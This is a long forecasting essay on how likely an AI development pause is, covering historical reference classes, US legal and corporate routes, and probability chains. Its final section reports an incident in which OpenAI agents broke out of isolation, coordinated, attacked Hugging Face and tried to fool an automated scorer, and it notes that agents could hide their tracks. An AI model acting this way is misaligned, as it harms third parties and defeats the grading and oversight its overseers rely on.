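*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, a 2023 essay by Matthew Barnett, gives a 10% to 50% chance of a legal delay of more than ten years. Barnett distinguishes moratoria that governments or scientists soon lift, such as the one on recombinant DNA, from those that become indefinite bans, such as the ones on human cloning. Nuclear testing, another of his examples of the second kind, is more complicated than he suggests. The nuclear powers stopped testing in 1958 and signed a treaty against tests above ground in 1963, but the Soviet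 Union resumed testing in 1961.

The announced length of a pause is a poor guide to how long it will last. Germany's nuclear moratorium after Fukushima was supposed to last three months but became a permanent phase-out. In January 2012, bird flu researchers agreed to stop some of their experiments for 60 days and did not resume for about a year. A forecaster might reasonably expect either a short AI pause or a very long one, with less probability in between. This may be partly why the Swift Centre's forecasters disagreed so much about whether a one-year delay would reach two years.

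Barnett expects governments to extend an AI pause by default because nobody can currently prove that a new model is safe. The economist Robin Hanson goes further in *This time is always different*, a 2026 post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He claims that no committee with the power to block a change until it judged the change good has ever gone on to allow it. The Asilomar conference and the review that ended the gain-of-function pause in 2017 are small-scale counterexamples. But biologists could test the risks of recombinant DNA cheaply, one organism at a time. Hanson doubts that people would learn much about AI during a pause, since most of what they know comes from using it.

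A long pause might also collapse because it is too hard to enforce. Barnett thinks that as computing gets cheaper, a ban lasting more than a few decades would probably require a global police state. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* replies that governments have restricted other technologies for a long time without one. The reply is fairly persuasive for a ten-year pause, during which training a frontier model would probably still need a large data centre, but less so for a fifty-year pause.

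### Counting with Laplace's rule

Laplace's rule of succession estimates a probability from a small number of cases. If *s* of *n* comparable attempts succeeded, the chance that the next one succeeds is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The rule assumes, before any evidence, that every success rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely. With no cases it gives 50%, and as cases accumulate they outweigh this assumption.

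A broad reference class includes all eight cases, with success defined as at least one major actor deliberately holding back for six months or more. Every case except the Baruch Plan meets that definition, so Laplace's rule of succession gives (7+1)/(8+2), or 80%.

A stricter test is whether all the leading actors held back for six months. This is closer to what would delay the world's first TED-AI, because a single company that keeps going can determine when it arrives. Recombinant DNA, human cloning and editing, and geoengineering pass, if the forecaster disregards He Jiankui's gene-edited babies. With three successes in eight cases, Laplace's rule of succession gives 4/10, or 40%.

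A narrow reference class might contain only technologies that at least one powerful government considered vital to its security or economy. That leaves nuclear power, biological weapons and atomic bombs.

| Reference class | At least one major actor held back | All leading actors held back |
|---|---|---|
| Broad: all eight cases | 7 of 8, so 80% | 3 of 8, so 40% |
| Narrow: three vital technologies | 2 of 3, so 60% | 0 of 3, so 20% |

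The same history supports estimates anywhere from 20% to 80%, even if everyone agrees on the facts. The 20% figure also depends heavily on the rule's starting assumption, because three cases are too few to outweigh it. A common alternative formula, (*s* + 0.5)/(*n* + 1), gives 12.5% instead.

These figures estimate the chance that a serious attempt at restraint succeeds, not the chance of an AI pause by some date, because the list contains only technologies that people seriously tried to restrain. If there were a 50% chance of a serious attempt before 2029, and any attempt took effect immediately, the chance of a successful attempt by then would be between 10% and 40%.

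What counts as one case can matter just as much. Suppose that states began or considered 35 nuclear weapons programmes, which is in the middle of Maas's range. Ten states have built a bomb, so 25 programmes stopped short, and the rule gives a 70% chance (26/37) that the next country will show restraint. If the invention of the bomb is the single case, restraint has no successes in one attempt, and the rule gives 33%. The country count would suit a forecast of which states will build their own frontier models, but it makes restraint look much too likely in a forecast of when the first TED-AI will arrive.

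A forecaster can estimate a yearly hazard rate by treating each year as an attempt. In the three years after the letter of March 2023, no government ordered a halt to large training runs, which gives a chance of 1/5, or 20%, for the fourth year. If the count starts in 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College gave the field its name, there are 70 years without a halt, and the chance falls to 1/72, or 1.4%. Neither starting date is obviously right. The early years provide almost no evidence because there was nothing anyone wanted to halt.

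### Missing cases and miscounted ones

Most of the eight cases are famous because restraint happened, and this selection bias inflates the count. AI Impacts searched for resisted temptations by brainstorming, reading and asking people for suggestions. That is a sensible way to learn when restraint works, which is the purpose of its project, but it cannot show how often restraint works because nobody searched as hard for failures.

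The bias could be large. Suppose historians have forgotten two failed campaigns for each of the eight cases. The broad count then falls from seven in eight to seven in 24, and Laplace's rule gives 31%. But if Maas is right that successes are easier to forget, and all 16 missing cases are successes, the estimate rises to 92%. A better sample would start with a list made before anyone knew the outcomes, such as every technology that a national legislature held hearings on in 1970, and follow each one forward.

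Some technologies also look restrained when they just failed to sell. One way to check is to look where no restraint applied. Supersonic flight over the Atlantic was not banned, yet only two airlines bought Concorde, both state-owned at the time. Fuel costs would probably have kept supersonic travel rare anyway. The American ban on supersonic flight over land may still have mattered a little, because it removed routes that could have helped pay for a better aircraft.

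Nuclear power does better on this test, since South Korea builds plants for about a quarter of the American cost, but the temptation was still smaller than it looks. AI Impacts estimates that, under better regulation, moving a fifth of American electricity from coal to nuclear power would save $16 billion a year in direct costs. That is about 4% of what Americans spend on electricity, and replacing natural gas instead would save very little. Cleaner air and a more stable climate would be worth more, but power companies can't charge for them. AI Impacts considers this the biggest reason to doubt its own cases, because it is unclear how much any one decision-maker gave up, even though society as a whole gave up a great deal.

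Several of Maas's examples have similar problems. He attributes the decline of electric cars after the 1900s to a belief that petrol cars were more masculine, but the batteries of the time were also poor. He also includes an AI case from the early 1990s, when the US military research agency DARPA ended a ten-year programme to build "machines that think". DARPA moved the money to more practical computing, so this was a change of priorities and should not count as a pause for safety.

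Removing doubtful cases lowers the strict count the most. The scientists at Asilomar conceded in their statement, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), that the new techniques had no practical application yet. Cloning would take decades to produce benefits, and the benefits of geoengineering would be spread across the world. A forecaster who drops these three cases because there was little temptation to proceed, and also drops supersonic aircraft, has four cases left and no strict successes. Laplace's rule then gives a probability of 1/6, or 17%.

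### Whether AI has a precedent

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that these cases are weak precedents because attempts to stop a technology fail when it offers quick and overwhelming advantages that nothing else can provide. They write that societies could restrain nuclear power because coal and gas were available as substitutes, and that the benefits of human cloning arrive too slowly for it to count as a counterexample. British bans on exporting industrial machinery did not keep the designs from spreading, and American controls on strong encryption collapsed within five years. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate jobs, so they have a commercial interest in this conclusion.

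Their argument is a good reason to doubt that anyone will forgo advanced AI forever, but a much weaker reason to doubt a pause, because they accept that delay may be possible. This concession matters more than the rest of the essay to a forecaster adding months or years to a predicted date. It also explains how Barnett could hold this view and his earlier forecast without contradiction.

Others compare AI with technologies that transformed whole economies. According to *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, pausing AI now would be like pausing electricity in 1880, because so much other progress depends on it. Hanson puts AI in the class of big changes of the past few centuries, most of which were also unprecedented in some way. He says opponents often blocked such changes in some large region for a time, so restraint does not look rare in this class. The electricity comparison is less useful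 to forecasters because nobody seriously tried to pause electricity, but it does suggest that a pause on AI would have opponents in nearly every industry.

If AI has no close precedent, past cases also can't support confident predictions that a pause will fail. The eight cases are still useful, but more for their individual features than for the overall tally. Maas lists conditions that helped past restraint and are weak or absent in AI: a long path to an uncertain payoff, no profitable uses along the way, control by one institution, and public aversion. A commenter on *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* adds that a company can train and release an AI system within a year and probably break even a few years later, much sooner than the owner of a nuclear plant. Enforcement is also harder. A half-built reactor is easy to recognize, but AI Impacts notes that a data centre training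 a model may look just like one updating a search engine.

The comparison with the recombinant DNA moratorium has become more favourable to a pause. In 2015, Grace noted that leading molecular biologists had organized that moratorium, while AI researchers rarely led efforts to reduce the risks of AI. By the autumn of 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies publicly supported some form of pacing. They have far more money at stake than the biologists did in 1974, but a government considering a pause would no longer face an industry united against it.

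A simple way to combine the strict figures is to take a weighted average. Three-quarters weight on the narrow class and one-quarter on the broad one gives 0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 40% = 25%. The weights are a matter of judgement, and the miscounted cases are a reason to go somewhat lower. A range of about 10% to 30% seems defensible for the chance that a serious attempt would stop every leading developer for six months. The chance that at least one developer holds back some of its work for a shorter time is far higher, as OpenAI and Anthropic showed in the summer of 2026.

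## Who in the United States could slow AI development

An AI company can stop its own work within days but has no authority over its rivals. Government bodies could stop all the American companies at once, but they differ in how fast they can act and who can overrule them. The table gives rough judgements about each route. The delays it lists hold only if no foreign developer takes the lead in the meantime.

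| Route | Who must act | Who can block it | Time to take effect | Plausible delay to TED-AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company alone | Its executives or board | Investors | Days | None to a few months |
| Companies together | Executives of every frontier company | Any company that refuses; courts, under antitrust law | Weeks to months | Months, perhaps over a year |
| President and agencies | The president or a department head | Courts, Congress | Days | Almost none from the 2026 measures; months if extended to training |
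| State law | A legislature and governor, above all California's | Congress, federal courts | About a year | Almost none from current laws; months from a limit on training |
| Local limits on data centres | A city or county | State governments; developers who build elsewhere | Months | Days to weeks |
| Courts | A judge, once someone sues | Appeals courts | Weeks for a temporary order, years for a final one | Usually none; months if a judge stopped training |
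| Act of Congress | Both chambers and the president, or two-thirds of both chambers | A Senate minority, the president, courts | Months to years | Months to years |

### Companies, alone or together

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some training in 2026 without asking anyone's permission, but when one company pauses, the others can carry on. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company that pauses alone could lose its place at the frontier without making the world safer. Its pause can delay the world's first TED-AI by no more than the company's lead, which is usually a few months at most.

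They also think that investors will not let the companies slow down. They cite an estimate from The Information, a technology news site, that Anthropic alone made agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. If those payments were spread evenly over ten years, Anthropic would owe about $1 billion a week even if it trained no models.

But a company that postpones a training run can use the same chips to serve paying customers. The commitments are therefore a bigger obstacle to holding back products than to delaying training, at least until customers start leaving for better models. Investors also seemed relaxed about a short delay. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after Amodei announced the postponement. One morning's share price is weak evidence, and a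 year's delay would test investors' patience much more than six weeks would.

Outside evaluators can inspect and warn, but they cannot stop anything, as Rosenbacke and colleagues note. Karpf doubts that they would stay independent. He argues that evaluators paid far less than the staff around them would eventually apply for jobs at the company, and he compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Still, an evaluator with good access could tell rivals whether a company was keeping a promise to slow down, which matters if several companies make the promise together.

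The closest thing to a joint commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies have since accepted deadlines, listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each must form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January, each must have minimum standards for those controls, and should aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

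None of this limits how fast the companies may develop AI, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." If all six companies meet the December deadline, forecasters will learn something about whether the companies keep their promises, but very little about the chance of a slowdown. The accord would matter more if it became binding, which the White House was considering when the companies signed, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

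On 30 November, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs limit capabilities directly by agreeing on how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise the limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Such an agreement could cause a long delay because it would set no date by which the limit must rise.

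Depending on the measure chosen, the limit might also barely slow a company that wants to advance quickly. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan offered to collaborate and disclosed his company's figures. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push labs towards more reinforcement learning. Such training can make a model much better at completing tasks without making it better at predicting text, so a company could stay under the limit and keep advancing.

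Any agreement between competitors must also comply with antitrust law, which forbids them to restrain trade together. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support for a slowdown by the companies' leaders amounted to such an agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The subscribers will need evidence that the companies agreed with each other, because it is legal for rivals to reach the same opinion independently.

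A signed pacing agreement would be much easier to challenge under antitrust law. Safety is not a reliable defence, either. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that price competition among its members would endanger the public. Amodei has asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman has said that safety work does not need to wait for one. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the chamber opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

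The threat of antitrust suits makes AI companies less likely to agree privately to slow development. But competitors can lawfully lobby for the same legislation, so the threat may also make them more supportive of a law that binds them all.

### The president and federal agencies

The federal government slowed the release of two companies' models in the summer of 2026 without a new law. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that the order encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to new models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had asked for 90 days. The order explicitly does not create mandatory licensing.

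Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed export controls, which restrict what foreigners may obtain from American companies, on Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports that the directive suspended access for every foreign national, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic, so the company disabled both models for all its customers. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

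OpenAI then limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. It had planned an open launch on 26 June but offered the model only to a small group of partners, and the administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July. The Center for American Progress, which opposes much of what the administration does, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that Trump has in effect taken control of frontier releases without explicit authority from Congress. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation had reached a similar view in June, describing the supposedly voluntary scheme in *What Should Be Done* (2026) as an involuntary system of preapproval.

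Access to Anthropic's models stopped for about 19 days, and clearance for GPT-5.6 took 12 days. Neither measure stopped a company from training its next model, so they probably had almost no effect on the date of TED-AI. The June directive covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so a similar order against an unreleased model could go further and prevent many of a lab's researchers from using it.

Forecasters can't easily tell when the government would use this power again because the rules are secret. The administration reportedly finished its framework for reviewing models in early August. In a letter on 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups urged Trump to publish it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted in October that outsiders still did not know which models it covered. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release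 it, according to The Information. With only two cases, forecasters also have little evidence for estimating how long a typical review takes.

An order that depends on one person's discretion can be imposed or lifted quickly. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) argues that Trump's order seeks to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability. Ordinary rulemaking means publishing a proposal, taking comments and defending the result in court, which often takes more than a year. A president who skips this process can act within days, but a company that sues has a better chance of getting the order struck down. So far companies have complied rather than sue, and they have reason to, since the same government will review their next model.

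Trump has promised to do "whatever it takes" to lead the world in AI, so he seems an unlikely source of a long pause. His willingness to hold back particular models over security fears is better evidence about the chance of a short one. The June order may also help a later president or Congress go further. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out that the order sets up a government benchmark for determining when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, which any mandatory system would need.

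Other agencies could use their existing powers more aggressively. Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who thinks the commission could do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm. In October the commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Such investigations usually take years and end in fines or promises, but companies find it much harder to drop a promise to a regulator than a pledge they made in an essay.

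### States and local governments

At least 38 states had passed an AI law by late 2025, according to *Trump's Executive Order on AI Creates a Dangerous Regulatory Vacuum*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. Very few of these laws concern frontier development. California's Senate Bill 53, one of the most relevant, requires developers to publish their security protocols and protects employees who report risks. It probably doesn't delay development measurably, but it makes a later restriction easier to write because regulators will know more about what the companies do.

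Among the states, California matters most because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters there. In 2024 its legislature passed a much stronger safety bill than the one that became law in 2025, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A new governor takes office in January 2027. A bill introduced early that year could become law by autumn and would usually take effect the following January, which is fast compared with Congress. A company might move some training to another state in response, but a law covering any developer that sells in California would be harder to avoid.

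The federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI. In 2025, Congress rejected a form of preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. That December, Trump signed an order directing his advisers to seek federal legislation overriding state AI laws, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). Another firm, Crowell & Moring (2025), wrote that the order more immediately threatens states with federal lawsuits and the loss of some federal funds.

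An executive order can't repeal a state law on its own. Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, found the final order almost identical in substance to a leaked draft whose legal problems he had already analysed. The order's threats may still discourage an undecided legislature. Preemption also means that forecasters can't treat the federal and state routes as independent. A weak federal law that cancelled stronger state laws could make a slowdown less likely, even though it would count as "federal AI safety legislation" on a prediction market.

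Cities and counties can refuse permission for the data centres where companies train and run models. In August 2025, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing land for a large data centre, and the developer pursued the project outside the city. A refusal like this usually moves or delays a data centre, and states can limit local governments' powers.

Losing some computing power may slow AI progress less than one might expect. If a company's computing power triples every year, losing 10% of it sets the company back by ln(1/0.9) ÷ ln 3 ≈ 0.1 years, or about five weeks. The company could shorten the delay by renting computing power elsewhere or cutting lower-priority research.

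Councils that refuse data centres are mostly worried about electricity bills, water and noise. If nobody meant to slow AI, a forecaster should treat any resulting delay as a technical slowdown and check that the model of computing growth doesn't already include it. By contrast, Senator Bernie Sanders called in December 2025 for a national moratorium on building data centres, partly to give democratic institutions time to catch up with AI. A moratorium would need an act of Congress.

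### Courts

On 12 November, nonprofits including the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen sued in San Francisco to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from further developing the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites the company leaders' own warnings about AI's threat to humanity.

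Courts are in theory one of the fastest routes to a complete halt, because a judge can issue a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that stops someone's conduct while a case continues, within weeks of a request. But the judge would have to weigh an uncertain future harm against the certain harm of closing down the main work of several enormous companies, and an appeals court could suspend the order almost immediately. Private plaintiffs suing under California's unfair competition law must also show that they lost money or property.

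California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). A case about one company's past conduct is much more likely to succeed than a demand to halt the field, and a settlement could require OpenAI to add safeguards that slow its work. The suit was less than a month old in early December, so there was little to learn from its progress.

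Lawsuits can also slow companies even when nobody wins them. In a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei says he wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they comply with every regulation. A company that expects to pay for accidents will test for longer before it releases a model. However, this mostly delays releases, and a company could still be tempted to train quickly in private.

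Four companies are defendants in both the San Francisco suit and the antitrust case. The plaintiffs in the San Francisco suit want a judge to make the companies stop, while those in the antitrust case accuse them of conspiring to slow down. If a judge ordered a halt, the companies could obey the order without an antitrust problem, because they would not have agreed with each other to stop.

### Congress

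Only Congress could impose a lasting limit on every American developer. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, and a spokesperson for Chuck Schumer, their leader in the Senate, said AI would be a top priority. But most bills need 60 of 100 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster, a minority's power to prolong debate. Overriding a presidential veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

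Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes two professors of public policy who disagree about the chances of AI legislation. Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects the administration to veto anything Congress passes, and thinks a bipartisan majority large enough to override the veto is possible but unlikely. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan is more hopeful because she thinks Republicans have learned that doing nothing hurts them and might now help pass a safety law.

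The record on overrides supports Cohen, since Congress had overridden only 112 of about 1,500 regular vetoes, or 7%, before 2025. But a veto seems less certain than he suggests, because an administration that already decides which models companies may release might accept a law confirming that power. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider giving presidents a clear but temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a way for Congress to reverse the decision. Trump might well welcome that power but object to those limits.

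The Center for American Progress describes two bills already before Congress, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address frontier risks. If the current Congress doesn't pass them before it ends in January, they will expire and members would have to reintroduce them. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, has also circulated a discussion draft, *The Great American AI Act* (2026).

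Anthropic privately circulated a draft bill until Politico published it on 16 October. Under the draft, the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and companies that evaluate models would not have needed a licence. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, in wording that Anthropic called "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite.

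Amodei's second essay on pacing, published six weeks later, goes considerably further. He wants five things in any federal law:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or start using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organizations they license, would test frontier models. The government could block a release, or even internal training, through a defined administrative process.
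- Every frontier company would have to accept embedded evaluators, as Anthropic already has.
- A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement.
- The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

He also now says that federal law should mostly set minimum standards, which states could exceed. The change in the burden of proof is probably more important to a forecaster. Under the October draft, development would continue unless the government persuaded a judge that catastrophe was imminent, whereas the November principles would let a regulator stop a training run it found unacceptably risky, and the company would have to challenge the decision.

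Parekh, again citing Reuters, reports that Amodei's proposed speed limit is a legal wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much more capable model to improve its successors. If each new model makes researchers 25% faster, as assumed earlier for Anthropic's 14-day wait, the legal wait would delay progress by 12 to 18 days per generation, or about seven to ten weeks over four generations. If each model doubles researchers' speed, the delay would be half the length of the wait, or four to six months over four generations. Companies could reduce the delay by training fewer, larger generations.

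Courts might strike down some such laws. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) argues that it is unclear whether the Constitution protects model weights as speech, but that any licensing system should include safeguards for speech anyway. A limit on the size of training runs seems easier to defend than requiring a licence to publish weights, because it does not restrict publication.

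Time may be the hardest constraint. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, warned that AI could go from "an amusing toy" to something like a country of geniuses in the several years that Congress can take to act. Congress can also act quickly, as when it passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001. But that law mostly expanded powers that agencies already knew how to use, whereas a new AI regulator would have to hire experts and write rules before it could stop anything.

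### A chain of probabilities for a federal law

A forecaster can break a route like this into steps and estimate the chance of each one, given that all the earlier steps have happened. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance that every step happens. The example below uses illustrative numbers for a law that lets a regulator delay or stop frontier training.

| Step | Chance, given all earlier steps |
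|---|---|
| A member of the new Congress introduces such a bill | 90% |
| Both chambers pass it by the end of 2028 | 20% |
| The president signs it, or Congress overrides a veto | 45% |
| Courts let it take effect | 80% |
| The rules come into force before TED-AI arrives | 50% |

The product is 0.90 × 0.20 × 0.45 × 0.80 × 0.50, or about 3.2%. If such a law would delay TED-AI by six months on average, the chance of one moves the expected date back by about 0.2 months (0.032 × 6).

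The probability of the last step depends heavily on when the forecaster expects TED-AI. Someone who expects it in 2027 or 2028 might give this step 15%, which lowers the total to 1%. Someone who expects it in the late 2030s might give this step 90%, for a total of almost 6%. The TED-AI date should come from a no-pacing forecast, because using a date that already allows for new laws would count their effect twice.

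The third step, in which Trump accepts a strong AI law or Congress overrides him, is the easiest to get wrong. Forecasters have to estimate its probability assuming that both chambers have already passed the law. Without that assumption, a forecaster might reasonably answer 20%, but a bill that got 60 votes in the Senate would probably have strong public support.

Suppose there is a 20% chance of intense public pressure. With it, Congress has a 60% chance of passing the bill, and there is a 70% chance that the president accepts it or loses an override vote. Without it, the chances are 10% and 7.5%. Overall, each step has a 20% chance, so multiplying them as if they were independent gives 4%. The correct figure is 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.075, or 9%, because public pressure makes both steps more likely. Once the bill has passed, the chance that the president accepts it or is overridden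 is 9% ÷ 20%, which is the 45% in the table. Using 20% instead would have lowered the final answer from 3.2% to 1.4%.

A single cause can also make one step toward a pause more likely and a later step less likely. Very fast AI progress might frighten Congress into passing a law but leave regulators less time to apply it. A bill written in a panic might also be easier to challenge in court. If public pressure leads a forecaster to raise the probability that a bill is signed, the forecaster should therefore consider whether the same pressure lowers the probability that the law is enforced or upheld in court.

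The number of steps can also distort the result. A forecaster who splits passage through Congress into six stages and gives each a 70% chance gets about 12% overall, even though 70% seems generous for each one. Forecasters can check for this by also estimating the chance of passage directly, then reconsidering the stages if the two estimates are far apart.

### Combining the routes

A slowdown can be much more likely than a federal law, because only one route has to work. Suppose the chance of delaying TED-AI by at least a month is 10% through the companies' own decisions, 8% through the president and agencies, 4% through state law, 3% through Congress and 2% through the courts. If the routes were independent, the chance that at least one works would be 1 − 0.90 × 0.92 × 0.96 × 0.97 × 0.98, or about 24%, which is about eight times the chance through Congress alone.

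Independence is a poor assumption here too, but this time it usually makes the answer too high. The public pressure that helps a bill through every stage in Congress also makes companies, governors and judges more willing to act, so successes overlap. If the less likely routes succeeded only when the companies had already slowed down, the chance of at least one success would be 10%. It would be 27% if no two routes ever both succeeded.

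Some routes instead make others less likely to work. Senators might decide that the White House Accord has dealt with the problem, or a weak federal law might override a strong one in California. Delays from different routes can also overlap. If OpenAI voluntarily stops training for three months and a federal order covers the same three months, the total delay is three months.

Forecasters can account for this by estimating the shared causes first. With the same 20% chance of intense public pressure, a forecaster might give at least one route a 60% chance of working under pressure and a 12% chance without it. The overall chance is then 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 12%, or about 22%, and most of the remaining uncertainty is about what could create that pressure.

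## Incidents and public opinion as triggers

Accidents can create political pressure much faster than campaigns can. AI forecasters call an AI-caused incident a warning shot if it is serious enough to change what governments or companies are willing to do. Because this definition depends on the response, nobody can be sure on the day of an incident that it is a warning shot. Forecasters therefore have to estimate the chance of an incident and the chance of a response separately. Political scientists have studied responses to disasters for decades.

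### Policy windows and focusing events

John Kingdon based *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) on 247 interviews with people who worked on American health and transport policy in the late 1970s. He concluded that problems, proposals and politics develop mostly independently in Washington. Officials notice a problem, specialists refine their favourite proposals for years, and elections and the national mood change who is willing to listen. A policy window is a short period when someone can bring together a problem, a proposal and political support. Kingdon thought that a disaster rarely has much effect alone, but has more if it confirms an existing worry or follows similar events, and if somebody has a workable proposal ready while people are still paying attention.

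In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland defined a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, causes harm or suggests greater harm to come, is concentrated in one place or group, and becomes known to officials and the public at about the same time. He compared how Congress and the press reacted to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that the reactions differed largely because of organized groups. Scientists and engineers used each earthquake to argue for better preparation, while hurricanes had few such advocates and led to less discussion of policy. After nuclear accidents, organized supporters and opponents fought over how to interpret them.

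Two American laws fit both accounts well. In July 1962, Americans learned that the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, nearly all of them abroad. Senator Estes Kefauver already had a drug bill before Congress, and a stronger version became law that October. Congress had argued about liability for oil spills for more than a decade when the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil in Alaska in March 1989, and a law followed 17 months later.

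But a ready proposal can still fail after an incident. After a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012, about 90% of Americans supported wider background checks for gun buyers. A bill to require them failed in the Senate the following April, with 54 of the 60 votes it needed. Gun owners' groups were at least as well organized as the bill's supporters.

Kingdon's account is hard to test because scholars usually identify a window after a law has passed, and can explain any failure by saying no window was open. Birkland's is easier because a researcher can list the events first and check what followed. Neither gives a probability, but both suggest that timing matters a great deal. An AI accident in 2027, with several bills already drafted, would be more likely to produce a law than the same accident in 2025.

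### Splitting the estimate into three parts

A forecaster can estimate the chance of a slowdown caused by an incident as follows:

P(incident leads to slowdown) = P(incident) × P(noticed and blamed on AI | incident) × P(action | noticed and blamed)

Severity affects all three terms, so it helps to do the calculation separately for each level of severity. In the example below, "action" means a government order, law or joint agreement that slows frontier training at every leading American company for at least a month. The figures are illustrative and cover one year.

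| Worst damage | Chance of at least one incident | Chance it is noticed and blamed on AI | Chance of action | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming behaviour, little damage | 90% | 70% | 3% | 1.9% |
| Some deaths, or more than $1 billion | 20% | 60% | 20% | 2.4% |
| Over 1,000 deaths, or more than $100 billion | 3% | 80% | 60% | 1.4% |

If the rows are independent, the chance that at least one leads to action is about 5.6%. The middle row contributes the most, although people who discuss warning shots tend to imagine a much worse incident.

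Forecasters can easily overestimate the chance that people will notice an incident and blame AI for it. If criminals used an AI system to cause a blackout, investigators might need months to discover the system's role, and the public might blame the criminals or the power company. Lowering this chance in the middle row from 60% to 20% would reduce the total to about 4.1%.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in, suspects that AI incidents will get harder to notice. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she calls the break-in a major warning shot but is not sure there will be another as clear before it is too late. More capable agents could hide their tracks better, and AI companies could cover up problems. A forecaster who raises the estimated chance of an incident as AI improves should therefore consider lowering the estimated chance that anyone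 notices it.

The table also doesn't account for repeated incidents. If five small incidents happened in a year, each with an independent 2% chance of leading to action, the chance that at least one would do so is 9.6%. Kingdon would expect later incidents to have more effect because they confirm a pattern, but people can also get used to such news.

### Five months after the Hugging Face break-in

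During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them worked together to attack Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), based on six days at OpenAI, reports that most of the attackers were seeking information about the automated scorer so that they could fool it. Cotra had expected a handful of agents trying to steal the answers to their tasks.

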